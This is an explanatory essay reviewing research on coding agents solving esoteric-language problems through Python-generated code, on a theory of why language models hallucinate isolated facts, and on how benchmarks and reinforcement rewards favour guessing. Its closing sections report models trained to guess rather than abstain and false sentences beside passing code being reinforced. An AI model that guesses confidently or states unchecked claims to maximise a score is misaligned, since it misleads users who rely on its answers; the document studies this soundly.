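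The models seem to have had trouble with Brainfuck because they had to carry out algorithms with nothing but cells and loops. Sharma and Chopra interpret the results as a sign that the models had picked up the syntax but failed at algorithmic reasoning, but neither claim is quite convincing. Brainfuck ignores every character that is not a command, so almost any text with matching square brackets is a valid program, and writing one is little evidence of knowing the syntax. The models also solved the same problems in Python, so they could work out the algorithms.

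Whitespace was the extreme case, because no model wrote a valid program under any condition. Sharma and Chopra fed a correct program through the tokenisers, which convert text to tokens and back, to check whether they merged or dropped runs of spaces. The tokenisers reproduced the program exactly. But the models kept adding visible text, such as an English introduction, even when the prompt told them to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The interpreter rejected any program with visible characters, although standard Whitespace ignores them. A more lenient interpreter might not have helped much, because the spaces between English words would still count as commands.

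Sharma and Chopra list the three worked Whitespace examples as solutions to problems in the benchmark itself, so a model could have scored 3.75% by copying them. The models still scored zero, which suggests that they had trouble producing invisible text in a single reply. The score therefore may not show whether they could reason about the language.

### The same problems for coding agents

Later the same year, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on the problems, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems for one language in a single session, with a short reference guide to the language and a folder for keeping files between problems. It could run programs on its own test inputs any number of times, then submit up to three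 programs per problem. After each submission, it received the number of hidden tests passed, out of six, but not the tests themselves.

The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved. The last column gives each agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean of the four | SWE-bench Verified |
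|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

GPT-5.4 xhigh missed one problem out of 320. In Whitespace, where every model had scored zero in the first study, three agents solved every problem, and even Kimi K2.5 solved nearly a third. Sharma and colleagues ran each combination of agent and language three times, and the number of problems solved never varied by more than two between runs.

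Claude Code solved 12.5% of the Brainfuck problems with Opus 4.5 and 80% with Opus 4.6. Access to an interpreter cannot explain the whole improvement, because the two agents in the first study had it too. Both the model and the testing conditions changed, so the two studies don't show how much each change contributed.

### Writing Brainfuck with a Python program

The agents' logs show that the strongest ones, GPT-5.4 xhigh and Opus 4.6, often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and the agents' instructions didn't suggest it.

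Opus 4.6 switched to this method on the fourth Brainfuck problem:

1. It wrote the first three programs by hand. They were all short, and the longest had 115 characters.
2. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, it wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand. This program failed the hidden tests.
3. It then wrote a Python library that gives names to memory cells, keeps track of which cell is current, and outputs the Brainfuck for small operations such as clearing a cell or copying it.
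4. It combined these operations into decimal arithmetic, with one digit in each cell and a separate cell for the sign.
5. It ran the Python program, which produced the 24,500-character solution, and this passed all six tests.
6. It reused the library on later problems. The program for multiplying two integers came to 27,631 characters.

The Python program keeps track of the memory cells. Suppose a digit is in cell 3 and the carry is in cell 12. In Brainfuck, moving from the digit to the carry takes nine `>` commands, and a program with only eight would change the wrong cell without any error message. In Python, the agent can write something like `move_to("carry")`, and the program calculates how many commands are needed.

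Mistakes also become easier to fix. In a separate session with looser rules, Opus 4.6 first wrote a generator that stored each number in one cell, and the resulting program passed two of the six tests. It worked out that large and negative numbers were causing the failures and rewrote the generator rather than the Brainfuck code. Much later in that session, when it had to find the least common multiple of two numbers, it planned to divide one number by their greatest common divisor and multiply the result by the other, because it already had code for finding the divisor and for multiplying.

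It is less clear how agents succeeded in Whitespace. Sharma and colleagues describe an 84-line Python tool that Opus 4.6 built before its first Whitespace problem and used from then on, but they also describe Whitespace solutions as often short or structured enough to write directly. The tool would explain the jump from zero, since a Python program can print tabs and spaces without any stray English text around them.

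### Testing whether the generators mattered

To test whether strong agents needed the generators they used, Sharma and colleagues told the two strongest agents to write the code directly and removed the tools that could run a generator. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems out of 80 to 27, and GPT-5.4 xhigh fell from 79 to 29. Scores also fell sharply on Befunge-98 but barely changed on Whitespace and Shakespeare.

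Generators clearly made a large difference in Brainfuck, though perhaps a slightly smaller one than the experiment measured. The researchers blocked generators by removing the agents' command line, which also ruled out its other uses, such as running a script that tests many inputs at once.

Without generators, agents solved 27 and 29 problems. Only 20 of the problems are easy, so each agent must have solved at least seven harder ones by writing Brainfuck directly. Sharma and Chopra had taken the complete failure on harder problems in the first study as a sign of "fundamental limitations" in frontier models. These results contradicted that conclusion less than three months later.

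Generators also worked in languages other than Python. When Sharma and colleagues required another language, Opus 4.6 solved 63 Brainfuck problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, compared with 64 using Python. GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust. An agent therefore seems to need some general-purpose language it knows well, and Opus 4.6 may be somewhat less fluent in Rust.

Weaker agents might have failed only because they did not think of the method. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them written advice drawn mainly from Opus 4.6's sessions. The advice was to write a generator in Python, store numbers as decimal digits, test many inputs, and fix the generator when a test failed. In another condition, the agents also received helper code. The Brainfuck code included functions for naming cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, and the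 Befunge-98 code was a small simulator. Neither contained a solution to any benchmark problem. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

| Agent | Language | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
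| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made little difference. With the helper code, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6 on Brainfuck and outperformed it on Befunge-98, while Haiku 4.5 hardly improved. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the two middling agents could use the method but had been unable to build the tools for it. This is a fair reading, but on Brainfuck the helper code also supplied much of the decimal arithmetic, which is the main obstacle in many of the problems.

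More local runs did not make up for the lack of a method. Sharma and colleagues limited the number of local runs per problem to 3, 5, 15 or 30, or set no limit. With more runs, Opus 4.6 improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero in both. Opus 4.6 solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many output tokens as Sonnet 4.6, because later problems took fewer tokens once it had a reusable method.

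### A wider spread than on familiar benchmarks

The best and worst of the six agents are 88.4 percentage points apart on the esoteric languages, compared with 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. The gap is 33.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 43.5 points on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming contest problems. Haiku 4.5 accounts for almost all of the LiveCodeBench gap, since the other five agents are within 3.2 points of one another.

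The agents' ranking also changes. Kimi K2.5 is ahead of GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified but comes last on the esoteric languages. A buyer who compared these agents only on Python bug reports would have little idea how they would perform in a language they had rarely seen. Different agent software is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Kimi K2.5 ran in a program called OpenCode, and when Sharma and colleagues moved Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 xhigh to OpenCode, each lost at most two problems per language.

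The 88.4 points still exaggerate how much the agents differ in general ability. Many of the Brainfuck problems require the same decimal arithmetic, so an agent that writes working code for it once can solve dozens of them, while an agent whose code almost works may solve only a handful. Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 problems to 64 when it was given that code. On SWE-bench Verified, fixing one bug helps much less with the next. The SWE-bench scores also come from both the developers and a testing company, Vals AI, so the conditions were not identical.

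GPT-5.4 xhigh scores 99.7% on the existing problems, which leaves almost no room to measure stronger models. Sharma and Chopra scheduled a first update for 1 November 2026, with at least 40 new private problems and a retest of every model.

### Rare languages and difficult languages

One objection to these studies is that models may do badly in languages like Brainfuck because the languages are difficult, and would still do badly after seeing plenty of examples. Müller, who invented Brainfuck, was trying to make the smallest possible compiler, not a convenient language.

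Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone does not explain frontier models' single-digit scores. They point out that AI systems have solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and improved on long-standing results in mathematics, and that models do well in Rust, which is less common than Python. One of the researchers wrote working solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only the documentation in the prompt and an interpreter. The tasks are therefore possible, and models can solve hard problems in familiar notation, but Brainfuck might still be hard for a model that had seen as much of it as of Python.

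The agents' scores suggest that difficulty matters a good deal. In a large collection of public code, Sharma and colleagues found roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files, one Befunge-98 or Whitespace file for every million, and one Shakespeare file for every ten million. Five of the six agents did worst, or tied for worst, in Brainfuck, where they should have done best if rarity decided the scores. Sonnet 4.6 solved 15% of the problems in Brainfuck and 70% in Shakespeare, which is about 100 times rarer.

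Tests on more practical languages suggest that rarity matters too. FORM was designed to manipulate very long algebraic formulas, mostly in particle physics, rather than to make programming difficult. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), none of the models tested on a set of FORM-specific tasks wrote a valid program without documentation. GLM-5.2, which scored zero on those tasks, completed 40.6% of another set whose problems were closer to general symbolic programming, again without documentation. The newer GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of that second set under the same conditions. How unfamiliar a request is therefore depends on the task as well as the language.

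Separating the effect of a language's rarity from that of its difficulty would take a controlled experiment. Sharma and Chopra suggest inventing a small language with syntax about as complex as a common language's, then varying how much of it a model sees in training. Voigt and colleagues had this kind of control over their training data, but their models were far smaller than the ones coding agents use.

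### Whether the detour through Python counts as generalisation

An agent that uses Python to produce Brainfuck has, in a sense, avoided the unfamiliar task, because most of what it writes is ordinary Python, which is near the centre of its training distribution. Hobbyists have also published compilers that turn other languages into Brainfuck, so the idea for the method may have come from the training data. On this view, the 99.7% mostly measures skill in Python, and the 27 and 29 problems solved directly are better estimates of how well the agents can use Brainfuck.

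But a generator only works if the agent understands the unfamiliar language. Every small operation in the library has to be correct Brainfuck, and the agent has to learn what each command does to the memory from the reference guide and its own test runs. The method reduces the unfamiliar part of the task to a few dozen short pieces that the agent can test one at a time. Human programmers do much the same when they write in a high-level language and let a compiler produce machine code. It seems reasonable to say that the whole system of model, tools and interpreter generalises, though the model alone is much weaker.

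The distinction matters less to someone who only wants a working program. Companies often have internal languages and configuration formats that rarely appear in public code, and an agent that can build its own tools may handle them well. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent designed for this kind of situation. It learns Cangjie, a new general-purpose language, by searching the official documentation and running code.

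Such methods rely on documentation that states the rules and an interpreter that exposes mistakes. Brainfuck's commands all fit on one page, and an agent can work out how to write programs from them. The title of someone's dissertation can't be derived from a set of rules.

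## Why rules are learned more reliably than isolated facts

Someone who has read a thousand Python programs can usually tell where the next colon goes, but reading a thousand birthdays doesn't help anyone guess the next one. Kalai and colleagues based a theory of pretraining errors on this difference between patterns and arbitrary facts, although their examples of patterns are spelling and grammar rather than code. They published it as a preprint in September 2025 and, in revised form, in *Nature* in April 2026. The theory assumes that the training text contains no false statements, so the errors it predicts would occur even with perfect data.

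### Writing an answer and judging one

The theory compares a language model, which writes text, with a judge, which only has to say whether a text is valid. It divides all the plausible texts on a subject into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half of the judge's test items come from the training distribution, so they are all valid, and the other half are picked at random from E. The judging error is the share of items the judge gets wrong.

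Any language model can act as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every text. It answers yes if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and no otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ.

The generation error is the chance that a text the model writes is wrong. The last term, δ, measures calibration in a limited sense. It is the difference between the share of training text that scores above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

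The proof treats accepted errors and rejected valid texts separately. Each text in E makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The judge accepts it only if the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, so every accepted error adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the judging error.

Suppose that 30% of the training distribution consists of valid texts at or below the threshold. The judge rejects them all, and they make up 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of what it writes also falls at or below the threshold. Very little of this can be valid, because there are at most |V| such valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, so 15 points of judging error become almost 30 points of generation error.

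A calibrated model that rarely writes errors must therefore be good at telling correct statements from incorrect ones. A calibrated model must make errors where no model could tell them apart reliably.

In the simplest case, the training data never mention a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It is correct to reject the 364 wrong dates, but it also rejects the real one, which makes up half of the test, so the judging error is 50%. With one valid date and 364 wrong ones, |V|/|E| is about 0.3%, and δ is zero because nothing scores above the threshold. The bound is then 99.7%, which matches the model's actual error rate of 364 in 365. If "I don't know" also counts as valid, the bound drops slightly, to 99.5%. If the model has learned the date, the judging error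 is zero and the bound no longer requires any errors.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the training penalty, and training should already have made that change in a flexible enough model. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

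### Facts that appear once

Applying the bound to a whole corpus requires estimating how often a model will be asked about something the corpus lacks. Alan Turing devised an estimate for problems of this kind, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next item drawn from a source is new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. For example, if we remove one birthday statement from a corpus at random, that person will be missing from the remaining statements only if they appeared exactly once, so thechance of removing such a statement equals the share of statements about people who appeared once.

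Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people the corpus never mentions. If users ask about people in the same proportions, a calibrated base model (one that has only been pretrained) will lack the answer about 20% of the time. A guess is right one time in 365, so the model should get at least about 20% of the questions wrong.

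The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the corpus mentioned 200 people once and another 800 five times each, it would contain 4,200 statements and the estimate would be under 5%. The errors also don't have to concern the people who appear once. Kalai and colleagues describe an ideal learner that memorises every date it has seen, even once, and still errs at about this rate, but only on people missing from the corpus.

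The exact theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

generation error ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of singleton facts, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The proof relies on the fact that an answer missing from the data cannot influence training. One can therefore imagine drawing the answer at random after training has finished, and no judge can be right about it more than half the time on average.

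The third term allows for chance in the sample. With 1,000 statements it is greater than 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the example only illustrates the idea. With 100 million it is about 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The theorem extends an earlier one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which did not cover prompts or answers such as "I don't know".

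### From birthdays to code

Kalai and colleagues write that models can learn patterns such as grammar and spelling with few errors, and that they rarely get country capitals wrong because every capital appears repeatedly in the training data. They do not apply the theorem to program code, so the rest of this argument is an inference from their work.

Python's syntax and its common idioms, such as opening a file or looping over a list, must appear millions of times in a corpus that includes much of GitHub. They also follow rules, so a judge that has learned them can assess a program it has never seen. The judging error should then be close to zero, and so would the minimum rate of generation errors that the theorem implies. Birthdays follow no such rules, so the judge can't use the ones it has learned to assess a claim about one it hasn't seen.

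However, the theorem only sets a minimum error rate. It explains why a base model gets isolated facts wrong, but it doesn't show that the model will get rules right. Counting the letters in a word follows a simple rule, and DeepSeek-V3 still failed at it. Kalai and colleagues attribute such failures to a poor model, one that cannot represent the rule well or has not learned it. Their clearest example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it sees only "out of" in both cases. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time across the two. Some rules also take too much computation to apply. Decrypting a message follows an exact rule, but a model without the key can't carry it out.

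Experiments such as Li and Webb's are evidence that models learn rules, because the models learned the general pattern once the training data were varied enough. The theorem explains the other half of the difference between code and facts.

Programs also depend on arbitrary facts, such as whether the author of a little-used library called a function `load_file` or `read_file`. If the name appeared once or never in a model's training data, the model has little to infer it from, much as with a person's birthday. Models sometimes invent function and package names.

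### How many facts fit in a model

Rules also take up less space than facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) includes a short counting proof. A model with W parameters of b bits each can be in at most 2^(bW) different states. If each of F names can go with any of v values, there are v^F possible tables of facts. A model that can store any of these tables needs at least that many states, so

W ≥ F × log₂(v) / b.

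An arbitrary birthday takes about 8.5 bits to store (log₂ 365), so a million take about 8.5 million bits and two million take about 17 million. But a program that works out the weekday of any date is a few lines long, whether someone uses it for ten dates or a million.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of small models by training them on random strings, which contain no patterns, and increasing the amount of data until the models could store no more. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. On ordinary text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorised less and generalised more. Training on more data than a model can store therefore seems to favour learning rules.

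Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of that text.

Estimates for facts in sentences are lower. Using invented facts, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models can store about 2 bits per parameter. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses a test of this type, in which models learn made-up biographies with about 47.6 bits of detail per person, not counting the name. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 42 million such people if it stored nothing else, but real models also have to store grammar, skills and much else.

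If facts cannot be compressed, newer models should not know more of them than older models of the same size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this with 1,400 questions, many of them obscure, such as the year an institution was founded or the field of a little-known computer scientist. Li left out questions that a model could answer by calculation. Across 93 open models, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. But in a set of 100 models with known release dates, newer models did not clearly score higher than older ones of the same size. On standard benchmarks, the size needed for a given score has been halving about every three and a half months. We would expect this difference if better training compresses skills but not isolated facts.

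Li's choice of questions may exaggerate the link with size. Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a more capable one got wrong, which removes cases that go against the trend. This selection does not obviously explain the lack of improvement over time.

### Recall and frequency in the training data

A model with limited space retains common facts more reliably than rare ones. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about a person, place or thing rose with the number of training documents that mentioned it. Mallen and colleagues found that models reliably remembered facts only about popular subjects. Both studies tested models that are now very old.

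In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in much newer models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for whether the works existed and were relevant. They used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, a scholarly database, as a proxy for the topic's frequency in the training data. Scores rose with that number in 37 of the 38 models. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works in OpenAlex, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

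For 16 models of known size, Smith and colleagues fitted the formula

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size explained 42% of the variation and topic frequency a further 18%. In this formula, making a model ten times larger helps about as much as giving the topic 1,600 times as many works. To score 0.90 on rural school dropout, a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the largest model in the study. That is a long way beyond the data and says nothing about models that can search.

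The smallest models mostly produced imitations of references. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models could recall less-cited papers. The median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

The results for rare topics probably somewhat understate the models' recall. A request for ten references on a topic with 32 works has few possible correct answers, however well a model has learned those works. The prompt also called for only the list, so the models had little opportunity to indicate that they could recall fewer than ten.

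When a model's training data are open, researchers can count how often a fact appears in them. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model called nanochat was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in over 50 training documents as when it appeared in one to five. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of Pythia-12B rose both with how often the training data mentioned a person or thing and with how often they used the particular name in the question.

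In *Verifiable Rewards Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked 700 sentences by hand and counted how often Wikipedia mentions each sentence's two main subjects close together. They found that 23% of the sentences were correct when Wikipedia never mentioned the two subjects close together, compared with 81% when it did so at least 20 times.

*LMEnt* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training data does not fully determine when a model learns or forgets it. It also found that models are more accurate when the training text names both subjects explicitly than when it refers to them indirectly. What a model has already learned also affects later training. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models that were trained further on new documents learned almost nothing lasting about rare subjects. They learned more about common subjects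 but soon lost much of it.

### Changing the frequency on purpose

Most of these studies are correlational, so common facts may be easier to learn for reasons other than frequency. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied how often statements were repeated in the training data. They used 10,000 true statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and trained very simple models that generate each item based only on the previous one. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. It stayed well below 100% partly because the models also became less calibrated, which lowers the theorem's minimum.

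The same trend appeared in T5 and GPT-2, two older families of language models, after training on invented biographies. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating a small part of the data. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, T5-Small's hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. Calibration seems to have the effect the theorem predicts. The repetition shifted the model's output towards statements it had learned well and away from uncertain ones.

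The method does not always reduce hallucination. In the GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced it by 8–10%, but late repetition increased it. The strength of the relationships also varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns use the theorem to predict the direction of effects, not exact error rates. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original theorem, reviewed the study for its journal, so it was not a test of the theorem by sceptics.

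### Models that decline to answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", disagreeing with researchers and journalists who have argued that language models will always hallucinate. They describe a program that never hallucinates, though it is of limited use, because it looks up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

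The bound allows this because of δ. A calibrated base model abstains only about as often as people do in its training data, though the data may contain many examples of people admitting ignorance. A model that always answers "I don't know" has a δ close to 1, because it gives a single answer with high probability, unlike the training text, so the minimum error falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in their sense.

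This seems to conflict with *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes confident hallucination as a form of miscalibration and calls for developers to train for better calibration. The disagreement is mostly about what "calibration" means. Hu and colleagues mean the usual match between confidence and accuracy, while Kalai and colleagues compare the probabilities of whole texts with the training distribution. A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 is calibrated in both senses, but a user who sees only the date it prints will still be misled. If the model output "I don't know" instead, it would depart from the training distribution but accurately reflect its lack of knowledge.

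Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. Working with Kalai and Vempala's original theorem, they prove that a model that innovates, meaning it produces statements that are not in its training data, will with high probability also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone cannot eliminate the problem once a model innovates. A model could avoid errors by repeating only what it has seen, as the database does.

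The calculator is harder to fit into this account, because it can produce sums that nobody has written down and get them all right. Das and Srivastava's proof excludes it by assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic or code, where a rule separates right answers from wrong ones. Nearly every long program a coding model writes is new, so coding models would be almost useless if the assumption held for code.

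Many real facts fall between these extremes. A university's founding year is arbitrary, but it probably lies between 1500 and 2025, and Li estimates that this range leaves about 9 bits to store. Such partial patterns narrow the likely answers without identifying the right one. They probably also make wrong guesses harder to spot.

The singleton explanation fits academic references poorly. Authors list their papers on personal pages and CVs, and other researchers cite them, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Yet chatbots have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. The capacity measurements and Smith and colleagues' results are consistent with this suggestion, since a model can be trained on a title several times and still fail to retain it. Post-training could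 teach a model to decline when it has not retained a reference, but most benchmarks give no credit for declining.

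## How scoring and reward favour guessing on facts and correctness in code

A student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question should guess if a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks put language models in the same position. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Its grading instructions still seem to award an "I don't know" only 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer that contains false statements gets 5 or 6.

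### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is better than abstaining under any grader that only marks answers right or wrong, provided at least one possible answer is right.

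Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. Guessing earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). An evaluator who wants answers only above a confidence of t should therefore set the penalty at

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 point. At 60% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. The expected score at 60% confidence is then 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.2 points, so it should answer. Giving t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

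The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. A made-up expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, but a made-up weight limit for a lift could do a lot. AA-Omniscience's net score applies a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer on any question, so it rewards guessing at any confidence above 50%.

### Two models with similar accuracy

In September 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, which Kalai and colleagues use to show how much an accuracy score can leave out.

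| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Not attempted | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51, both below the 0 that a model would score by never answering.

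Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison, and o4-mini again had the higher accuracy, 20.6% against the newer model's 16.0%. They then told both models to make their best guess, because only right answers would earn credit. The newer model went from abstaining on 63.2% of questions to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so o4-mini had been ahead only because it guessed more.

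By subtraction, only about 9% of the newer model's extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave before the instruction. It had therefore been abstaining mainly on questions it could not answer, which suggests it had some ability to recognise them.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which each benchmark question includes its scoring rule. A question might end with a note that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. The evaluator can then vary the penalty and check whether the model abstains more as it increases.

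They tested the proposal on SimpleQA with four models and a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it returns the first answer. Otherwise, it says it doesn't know. The table shows average scores per question with and without this consistency check.

| Model | No rule stated, accuracy | Penalty of 0 stated | Penalty of 1 stated |
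|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the questions stated no rule, the check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models. A developer who cared about the accuracy score would have had a reason to leave the check out. When the questions stated a rule, the check raised every score.

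The results at a penalty of 1 are more informative than the improvement at a penalty of 0, because Kalai and colleagues changed the method at 0. Abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalised, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. Stating the penalty of 1 also helped without the check. Under that penalty, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

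The experiment shows that existing models respond to a stated penalty, but it did not train any model. Kalai and colleagues expect developers to build models that are better at abstaining once the main benchmarks reward it. This is plausible because developers compete on those scores. They acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be. A model could learn to abstain when a question states a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't.

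### Rewarding programs that pass their tests

Scores influence which models developers release, but rewards change a model's behaviour directly. For code, developers commonly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which repeats a short loop:

1. The model writes several programs for the same task.
2. A sandbox runs each program against the task's tests. A program that passes them all gets a reward of 1, and any other program gets 0.
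3. The training procedure compares each program's reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the above-average programs more likely and the others less likely.

GRPO, a popular algorithm for the third step, subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight programs pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program gets a value of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the model has nothing to learn from them. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

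A refusal to write a program earns no reward in this loop, just like a program that fails. This does little harm in code, because a failed attempt uses only some computing time and the test exposes the error. Practice can also improve later attempts, since what the model learns about loops or sorting applies to other programs.

The same reward has a different effect on isolated facts. Rewarding a lucky guess at someone's birthday might teach the model that date, but it won't help the model get other people's birthdays right. For those questions, it only teaches the model to give a date whenever someone asks for one.

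Coding rewards also leave part of a response unchecked. A model may state alongside its code which version of a library introduced a function, but the tests check only the code. Fan and colleagues point out that standard GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, so if the program passes, training reinforces a false sentence next to it as strongly as the code.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement finetuning makes models less willing to decline to answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that models refused unanswerable questions less often after this training, and that adding unanswerable mathematics problems to the training reduced the effect. *TIAR* (2026), which trains models to abstain, describes a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards as a good test taker that guesses instead of abstaining.

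### Why facts are harder to check during training

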